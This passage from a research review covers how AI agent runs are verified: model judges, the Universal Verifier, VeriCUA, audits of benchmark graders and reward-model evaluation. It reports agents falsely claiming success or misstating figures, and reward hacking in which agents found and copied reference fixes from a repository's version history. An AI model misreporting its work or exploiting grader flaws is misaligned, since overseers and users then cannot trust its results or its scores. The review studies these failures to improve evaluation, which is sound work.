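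In both experiments, the judges got much of the information they needed from the text. This is risky because the text includes the agent's own account of its work. In one example from Lù and colleagues, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge accepted the run.

Sun and colleagues believe that this reliance on the agent's account makes judges lenient. Their experiment shows that judges rely on the account, but not that it makes them lenient. If it does, judges should accept fewer failures when the agent's claims are removed, and average accuracy figures can't show whether that happens. Removing the whole text made the judges less accurate on average, which suggests it would be a poor remedy.

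### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues illustrate the Universal Verifier's procedure with the task of finding the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buying it on Amazon.

1. **Write the criteria.** A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission. In an early version, a single call wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tailored them to what the agent had done. Another call now checks whether the criteria depend on each other.
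2. **Score the text.** The model grades each criterion using only the agent's text and actions.
3. **Match screenshots to criteria.** A separate call for each screenshot rates its relevance to every criterion. In the example, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the purchase, while the last one scored 0 and 10.
4. **Extract the evidence.** The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion, preferring later ones when scores tie. The model then records what each of them shows about the criterion.
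5. **Check the assumptions.** The model compares the criteria with this evidence and drops any whose conditions didn't arise.
6. **Score again with the screenshots.** The evidence now overrides the agent's claims. The agent in the example lost a point for misreading the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". In another run, this step caught an agent reporting a 6.2% improvement when the page it had visited gave 2.8%.
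7. **Look for side effects.** One agent was supposed to compare shipping options for a car part but also put the part in the cart.
8. **Judge the outcome.** The model gives a separate verdict on whether the user got what they asked for.

The text-only pass is there because a model that sees the screenshots may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account. Developers can run the last three steps several times, then take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict.

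The typical run has 47 screenshots and takes 65 calls: three before the verifier processes any screenshot, 47 for relevance, ten for evidence and five for the remaining steps. The relevance calls can run in parallel on a smaller model.

### The same model in different judges

Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges with GPT-5.2 and their own verifier with other models to separate the effect of a judge's design from that of its underlying model. The table combines the results for outcome verdicts on the 140 internal runs of CUAVerifierBench.

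| Model | Judge | Kappa | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 36% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 0.43 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.64–0.68 | 0–1% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa with each of the three models, so its design seems to help. A better model alone doesn't reliably raise kappa. WebJudge's kappa fell after the switch to GPT-5.2 because it rejected many more successful runs.

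How lenient the verifier is still depends heavily on the model. Rosset and colleagues emphasise that their verifier accepts almost no failed runs, but with GPT-4o it accepts more than a third of the failed runs. The 140 runs were also the verifier's development data, so the table probably overstates how much the design contributes.

In another test, all the models scored runs using criteria written by GPT-5.2. o4-mini's kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.66 and it accepted 7% of failures instead of 15%, but GPT-4o barely improved. Good criteria can therefore help a weaker model, but they don't make up for poor scoring.

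### Why screenshots can matter in one design and not another

Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to how it handles screenshots. But when Sun and colleagues varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen, each judge's accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend.

These results are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Sun and colleagues added screenshots from the end of the run to a single prompt, and the model could ignore them and rely on the text. Even sixteen final screenshots leave out most of an 80-step run. The Universal Verifier can pick a screenshot from anywhere in the run, and a separate call has to record what the screenshot shows about a particular criterion.

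The benefit may also be concentrated in long runs, and an average over all runs would hide this. When Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on OSWorld, agreement with the benchmark's scripts fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, and the share of failures accepted rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete. But longer runs often involve harder tasks, so missing screenshots may not be the only cause.

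Selecting relevant screenshots doesn't seem to be enough by itself. WebJudge also selects them, but with GPT-5.2 it had a lower kappa than the WebVoyager judge, which simply receives up to 30 screenshots. That comparison is confounded too, because the judges also see different parts of the agent's text.

None of Rosset and colleagues' experiments changes only the screenshot handling, and they estimate that better criteria produced about half of the verifier's improvement during development. Their results therefore support the whole design but don't show how much of its advantage comes from how it handles screenshots. Running the Universal Verifier with the last five screenshots instead of the ones it selects would test this directly.

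### An AI agent as the designer

One of the researchers developed the Universal Verifier, including about 2,000 lines of prompts, over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then deleted the prompts and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones. They left the surrounding program in place and gave Claude Code their design principles. After each change, Claude Code measured the verifier's agreement with the human labels on the 140 internal runs, and it had to undo any change that made the verifier accept more failures. A second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorised test examples.

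The AI-designed verifier levelled off after about a day at a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. The 5% figure is about right, but 0.55 is nearly 80% of 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual mistakes. The expert had found more general rules, such as separating minor faults from ones that defeat the purpose of the task.

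When the agent started from the expert's prompts, it beat the expert's best score. Its most useful change was to show the process score to the model that judges the outcome. If the process score was at least 95%, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could mark the run as failed.

Some of this improvement may be noise, since kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when the prompts stayed the same. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa fell, then accepted them after rerunning the previous version and finding that the earlier high score had been lucky. A small gain on these development runs might also not carry over to new runs. The result is specific to Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better.

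### Reruns, extra reasoning and cost

A judge can change its verdict even when its prompt and evidence stay the same. When Sun and colleagues reran judges with some randomness in their word choice, 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. Such judges are reliable enough for an average benchmark score, but not for training, where each verdict becomes a label or a reward.

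Some judges are noisier than others. In *CUARewardBench*, the published rates imply that two runs of GLM-4.5V with the same prompt disagreed on 40 of 272 trajectories, or 15%. Im's judge of customer-service conversations changed only about 2% of its verdicts.

Changing the screenshots flipped 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the judge does. The comparison is rough, because in the screenshot experiments the models always chose the most probable next word, which should make them more consistent.

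Longer reasoning helps weak judges most. In OSReward, it added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest.

A stronger model also costs more. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 8 cents per run, while Gemini 3 Flash cost about 0.2 cents and was less than three points behind on the full set. However, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 20% of failures on the full set and 56% on the hard set, compared with 11% and 30% for Opus.

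### Voting and abstaining

Another way to spend more on a verdict is to ask several judges. *CUARewardBench* compares its unanimous rule, which abstains when the three judges disagree, with a majority vote of the same judges. They are GLM-4.5V with the short, lenient prompt, and GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the long, stricter one. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Runs | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
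|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all runs | 272 | 226 | 83% |
| Runs on which all three agree | 178 | 163 | 92% |
| Majority vote on the other runs | 94 | 63 | 67% |

The best single judge was right on 223 runs, so the majority vote corrected a net of only three verdicts. The unanimous rule looks much better because it abstains on the 94 runs that are hardest for the judges, about 35% of the set.

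Combining strict and lenient judges also helps, because a run that even a lenient judge rejects has probably failed. With only the two strict judges, 84% of unanimous rejections were correct. Adding the lenient judge raised this to 93%, while precision stayed at about 90%.

Sun and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right

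0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%

of the time. The actual result was about 91%, so at least two of the three judges were wrong on about 9% of the runs, not 3%. They often make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in Sun and colleagues' pool was right. This doesn't show that anyone could tell which judge to believe, because a pool of one judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100%.

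The two studies therefore agree about majority voting, and the larger benefit in *CUARewardBench* comes from abstaining. Sun and colleagues used the same idea to build training data for OS-Shepherd. They kept only the trajectories on which almost all of the strong judges agreed, about 85% of the total.

Developers collecting training data can discard runs the judges disagree on, but discarding them when scoring an agent would bias the score. People could label those runs instead. Judges can also agree and be wrong, as they were on 15 runs in CUARewardBench, where the verdicts were unanimous. When they judged single steps, they agreed on only 45% of them and were wrong on about 17% of those.

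### Judges that inspect the environment

A recording sometimes lacks the information a judge needs. One task in CUARewardBench was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but the screenshots didn't show the file size. A judge with access to the computer could check the size directly.

Such cases seem to be rare. CUARewardBench examined 53 errors by GLM-4.5V, and missing evidence explained only one. More often, the judge reasoned badly, misread a screenshot or misunderstood an action. Direct access might still prevent some of these mistakes, since reading a setting from a file is easier than inferring it from a screenshot.

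Shi and colleagues tested this on AJ-Bench by running two models as judges with and without tools. The tools let the judges search the web, query databases, and inspect files and programs. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs.

| Type of task | GPT-5 mini: without tools | With tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
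| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| File systems | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| **Average** | **59.0** | **72.4** | **64.5** | **77.3** |

Tools raised every score, and the averages rose by about 13 points. A judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, so the averages without tools are poor. The largest gains came on PowerPoint tasks, but each type of office task has only 24 to 42 runs.

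Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge without tools, averaging 75.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored slightly higher, but GPT-5 mini with tools did not. Tools can therefore make up for some of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model.

Access to tools doesn't help a judge that uses them to check the wrong thing. Being able to query the databases raised GPT-5 mini's score on database tasks by less than two points. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, with most of the benefit coming from the first few. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

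*VeriCUA* adds rules for what counts as evidence. Its verifier first looks around the computer or the recording, then writes a list of requirements. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before seeing the run to avoid tailoring them to the agent's behaviour. VeriCUA addresses the same risk by allowing a mandatory requirement only if the instruction justifies it. The verifier can use what it finds on the computer to decide where to look, but not to add to what the user asked for.

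The verifier then chooses its own checks, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. If the agent says it saved a note, the verifier can check the file, but it can't treat the statement as proof that the requirement was met. It marks a requirement as unmet only when separate checks give negative results. If no mandatory requirement has failed but the evidence doesn't settle one of them, the verifier abstains.

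The table compares this verifier with a judge that reads the run once and with a model-written script that checks the computer once. All three use Gemini 3 Flash.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld: successes accepted | Failures accepted | OSWorld: successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass judge | 69.7% | 15.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| Generated script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
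| VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

In both environments, VeriCUA accepted about half as many failures as the single-pass judge. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it also accepted more of the successes. The generated script could inspect the computer too, but it accepted about as many failures as the single-pass judge. VeriCUA's improvement seems to come from the ability to choose further checks based on earlier results.

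Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from abstaining, because the table counts abstentions as rejections. VeriCUA abstained on 18% of the AndroidWorld runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs. The published figures imply that about half of the OSWorld abstentions were on successful runs. In reinforcement learning, treating these abstentions as failures would penalise the agent for work the verifier couldn't confirm.

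The reference labels in this comparison come from the benchmarks' own graders, not from people. Those graders often check the same files and settings that VeriCUA can read, so VeriCUA can probably agree with them more easily than a judge that sees only the recording can. If a grader checks the wrong file or too few conditions, a verifier that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

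## Audits of the graders that agent benchmarks already use

Many agent benchmarks publish recorded runs together with the official verdicts, so researchers can take a sample and check whether the verdicts were right. What they learn depends on which runs they sample. If a benchmark accepts a share q of an agent's runs, then

true success rate = q × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of failures that are wrong)

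Most audits cover only passes or only failures, so they can show that a grader makes a certain kind of mistake but not whether the overall score is too high or too low. Suppose an agent's official score is 50%, and an audit of the failures finds that 10% of them were really successes. Correcting only those errors would raise the score to 55%. But if 20% of the passes were also wrong, the true rate would be 45%, and the official score would be too high.

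### Successful runs that scripts reject

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had experts label both the runs that the benchmarks' scripted graders passed and the runs they failed. Against those labels, the graders had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs. They accepted only two-thirds as many runs as the experts did (recall divided by precision).

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. That answer would have satisfied a person who asked the question, but the grading script failed the run because it required an exact match with "Acadia National Park".

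The scripts had higher precision than any model judge in the same test but lower balanced accuracy than the most precise of those judges, which was built on GPT-4o. About 27% of the runs in the dataset succeeded, which implies that the scripts accepted roughly 4% of the failures. The GPT-4o judge accepted about 13% of the failures but also 83% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy was about 85%, compared with 76% for the scripts.

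The scripts also penalised some agents more than others. On WebArena, they lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate by 24 points but Qwen2.5-VL's by four. Such differences can reverse a ranking, as happened with GPT-4o and Qwen. They may arise because some agents answer in full sentences more often than others.

The experts may have been too generous, since Microsoft's reviewers later rejected 8 of 30 (27%) success labels from this dataset. Even if the same share of all the success labels were wrong, and the scripts had correctly rejected every one of those cases, the scripts' recall would rise only to about 76%.

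Dong and colleagues compared two groups of people with two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, on 104 runs from a larger audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Only the models reviewed the other 46. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader rejected a success | Task was broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
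|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** | **15.3%** |

Grader errors and broken tasks need different repairs. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the run as a failure. Changing that verdict to a pass would fix the score. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery, so the task should not count toward the score. The broken AssistantBench tasks used the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

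The 15% isn't directly comparable with the 44% that Lù and colleagues found, because the 15% is a share of the rejected runs and the 44% is a share of the successful ones. Lù and colleagues' figures imply that about 24% of the runs the scripts rejected on WebArena and 15% on VisualWebArena were successes, close to the 22% and 13% that Dong and colleagues found. The web runs in both studies come from the same dataset, so this agreement supports the labels but doesn't show that the rates hold for other agents.

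WorkArena's graders check specific records and fields in the office software, which may be why the audit found no wrong rejections there. But the audit had only 24 runs to go on, so the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers and what they can see. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, each reviewer judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. When Dong and colleagues hid the screenshots from the two models, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit that relied on text logs would therefore have missed about 40% of these errors.

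### Passes that the agent didn't earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined only runs that had received full credit, 3,810 in total across five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations and developed three of the five benchmarks (SWE-Bench Pro, MCP Atlas and SWE Atlas).

They call a pass unearned if the solution doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test. They count an unearned pass as a violation, their term for reward hacking, only if there is evidence of a concrete way of getting around the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. Without that evidence, an unearned pass may only mean that the grader was weak.

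A program first scanned each run for warning signs, such as commands that search a project's version history. A language model then gave a verdict, and a second model tried to overturn it. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. Every pass counted as legitimate unless a model found evidence against it.

The published counts give these totals, with each task counted once per model:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed, all models | Unearned | Share | Range across models |
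|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 458 | 173 | 38% | 4–75% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 125 | 29 | 23% | 6–41% |
| SWE Atlas (test writing) | 312 | 22 | 7% | 0–19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 559 | 28 | 5% | 0–13% |
| MCP Atlas | 1,937 | 61 | 3% | 1–5% |
| **All** | **3,391** | **313** | **9%** | |

The overall 9% is specific to this mix of models and tasks. Of the 196 violations, 110 came from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, mainly because the repository given to the agent still contained the future commit that fixed the problem. In one run, the agent searched the version history, found that commit and displayed the reference solution.

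Whether such a pass is a grading error depends on how the verdict is used. The copied patch works, so the pass is correct as a verdict on the code. But it is misleading as evidence that the agent can fix bugs, or as a reward in training. In other cases the work itself fell short. On MCP Atlas, for example, an agent said it had verified facts about a painting, but those facts didn't appear in the text it had retrieved.

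A few of the verdicts seem harsh. One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the grading criteria called for an existing one. Luo and colleagues count this as unearned, though not as a violation. Many users would consider the choice of file a minor fault.

On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models from a developer had passed, the share with violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of those tasks and committed violations on 11% of them. Part of this fall comes from its passing fewer tasks, but Fable 5 committed violations on 67% of the same 36. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

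A change in agents' access to the version history or the internet could explain some or all of the drop, so the drop doesn't establish that the newest models are more honest. The runs came from existing evaluations, and Luo and colleagues didn't standardise this access.

The human validation is small. Two of the paper's authors labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87%), but kappa was only 0.25 because most labels fell into one category. When they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated procedure matched them on all 31. That result excludes the eight runs on which they disagreed. Even for clear cases, 31 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

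Finding the cause of an unearned pass doesn't guarantee an easy repair. In one task, a repair removed the reference solution from the version history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the machine. The old shortcut failed when replayed, but one of seven new attempts found the copy of the test.

### Graders given answers with known errors

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested graders with planted errors, as the developers of MBABench-2.0 did. The graders were for 38 office tasks from Scale's own training data. Coding models had written 603 such graders, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. The researchers changed the most important number in the document for each of the 38 tasks, and none of the graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by 0.4% to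 10.7%.

The small deductions come from averaging. If a financial report has 20 equally weighted checks and only one covers the headline figure, a report that gets that figure wrong but passes every other check scores 95%. Training on this score would reward that report almost as much as a perfect one, although the wrong figure could lead a reader to make a bad decision. Shi and colleagues at Scale recommend failing the whole document when an essential fact is wrong and using the detailed score only for the rest.

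They also found problems with model judges. One judge gave three identical copies of a document scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Another gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared its input had dropped the charts. The judge still marked the items about the missing charts as correct, while stating that it couldn't verify them. When the researchers added the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and the judge caught an error in another memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain.

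These results concern Scale's own graders, and Scale has a commercial interest in showing that graders are hard to build. It presents less evidence about OSWorld 2.0, a public benchmark, and all of it comes from two tasks. In one, the agent fills in a checklist from ten files, and the grader gives 1 or 0 after a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1. Shi and colleagues treat this as a ranking error, but a stronger model can make a mistake on a task that weaker models get right. The other task's grader gives no credit for a correctly scheduled meeting if the formatting or timing differs slightly. Neither example shows how often OSWorld 2.0's graders are wrong.

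*Veritas* (2026) reports a broader test of public benchmarks. For graders written as programs, an AI agent read the code and wrote answers it expected the grader to misjudge. A second agent tried to refute each suspected fault, and the researchers counted a fault only after running the grader.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
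| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

Even if a third of the tasks have faulty graders, a third of the scores aren't necessarily wrong, because agents may never produce the answers that expose these faults. Such tests are still useful before a benchmark is released, when there are no runs to audit. They also reveal faults that a future agent might exploit, deliberately or not.

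### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Software tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. People who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

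The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' standards evidently differ or have changed since the original decisions. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. The published figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The adjustment raises this to about 55%, so maintainers would still reject nearly half of the passing patches. Across all issues, the models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores.

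The adjustment assumes that the maintainers judged AI patches as harshly as human ones. It may be slightly off, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR got similar results when it counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which means the tests had accepted faulty patches. They rejected others over the style or quality of working code, which SWE-bench's tests aren't meant to measure, so the gap partly reflects a stricter definition of success. METR also points out that the agents couldn't respond to reviews, as human developers normally can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

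METR also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected, and few other audits check both accepted and rejected patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. According to OpenAI, such errors can occur because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions.

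A smaller review in METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff inspected 15 of the patches and considered none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and of those, one lacked some core functionality and all four had inadequate tests of their own. The agent's unfinished work was still often useful. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the average task from scratch.

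### A judge that agrees with itself

In Im's test of GPT-4.1 mini as a judge on τ²-bench, the model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the official scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations.

The judge's leniency helps explain both numbers. It accepted about 96% of all conversations, including 92% of those that the official scoring failed. A judge that accepted 96% of conversations at random would give the same verdict twice about 92% of the time, so this judge was consistent mainly because it accepted nearly everything. A judge that accepted every conversation would match the official scoring 53% of the time.

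To find out which grader was right, Im weighted the 120 human-labelled conversations to represent the full set. The published figures imply the following error rates on whether the agent handled the request correctly:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official scoring | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 97% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 74% | 77% | 30% |
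| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58% | 97% | 92% |
| Accept everything | 57% | 100% | 100% |

The official scoring was closest to the human labels, but it scored 18% of the conversations incorrectly. Its false passes and false failures nearly cancelled out, so its success rate of about 53% was close to the 57% from the human labels. An audit of only the conversations it marked as failures would have missed the false passes, which raise the success rate.

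The simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. For example, if an airline's policy forbids a cancellation that a customer requests and the agent cancels the booking anyway, the rule fails the run. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, while GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly all of them even when it could read the full conversation.

The rule's perfect result is partly circular, because Im's definition of a forbidden change includes the condition that the rule checks. The judge's failure to notice the forbidden changes is more informative. The rule also needs somebody to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and it can't tell whether a permitted change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people considered the agent's decision about changing data wrong, mostly because the agent made an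 expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

How much a better model helped depended on the prompt. Without the policy document in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the document, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. The human labels also have limits, since the only two annotators were Im and someone from the same organisation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly but only 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy, so Im draws no conclusion about which grader judges compliance best.

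### Web benchmarks rescored by another verifier

Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to rescore hundreds of runs from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks of tasks on live websites. The official grader for each benchmark is a model judge (WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web).

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, official grader | Success rate, Universal Verifier | Share of the verifier's rejections that the official grader accepts |
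|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |

Changing the grader halves Fara-7B's score on both benchmarks. GPT-5 scores higher with either grader, but its lead on WebVoyager grows from 16 points to 33.

Rosset and colleagues call the last column the official graders' false positive rate. They treat the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the truth, because no person labelled these runs. But on the external human-labelled set, the verifier rejected about 31% of the successes and accepted 8% of the failures. If an agent truly succeeded in 70 of 100 runs, a verifier with those error rates would reject about 22 successes and 28 failures. An official grader that made no mistakes would accept 22 of those 50 rejected runs, so this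 method would give it a false positive rate of 44%. If the agent had only 15 successes, the same grader's rate would be about 6%.

Much of the 49% for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web could therefore come from the verifier's own mistakes. The 23% for Fara-7B is harder to explain that way, and people have labeled 106 of that agent's runs on the same benchmark. WebJudge, the official grader, accepted about 51 of them. People counted 29 as successes before they saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts and 17 afterwards, so WebJudge was too lenient with this agent by either set of labels.

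## Whether benchmark scores predict results in selection and training

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how a reward model will perform in selection, where it picks one of several answers. They predict results much less reliably in training, where the reward model's scores are used to change the model that writes the answers. Researchers have tested both uses by giving several reward models with known benchmark scores the same job and comparing the results. Most of this evidence comes from single written answers, and there is little of it for agent trajectories.

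### Choosing among sampled answers

In best-of-N selection, a language model answers the same question N times and a reward model picks the answer to keep. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model. The questions came from seven existing tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. For each question, the researchers graded only the answer that the reward model scored highest. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

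Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality was the most closely related to these results. Math scores were especially useful for predicting results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests requires the skills those domains measure.

The generator was deliberately weak because stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the reward models had little to choose between. The 0.87 figure therefore applies when the sampled answers differ in quality.

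Including reward models of widely varying quality also raises the correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of the reward models they trained, including three poor ones trained on flipped preferences. RewardBench 2 scores correlate with best-of-16 results at about 0.92 across all 17 models, but at about 0.66 without the three poor ones. The older RM-Bench, from 2024, does at least as well on the same models, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.81. Both benchmarks separate good reward models from bad ones better than they rank the good ones.

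A judge can also agree reasonably well with reference scores and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices captured:

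recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

Each term is an average quality. A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that picks at random has 0%. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21% and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

The correlation of 0.47 was misleading because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones. A judge can get a high correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

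Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, the selection is random and the average quality is 0.74. A judge that always picks the second-best answer does worse, at 0.70, because it never picks the best one.

In the experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg had it compare the two answers directly in a separate test on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The gains were also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers. The reference scores came with the dataset, and any noise in them would make the judge's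 recovery look lower than it was.

### Training the same model with different reward models

Testing a reward model in training takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to train a new language model for each reward model and then evaluate it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models that were prominent at the time, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the results to check their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

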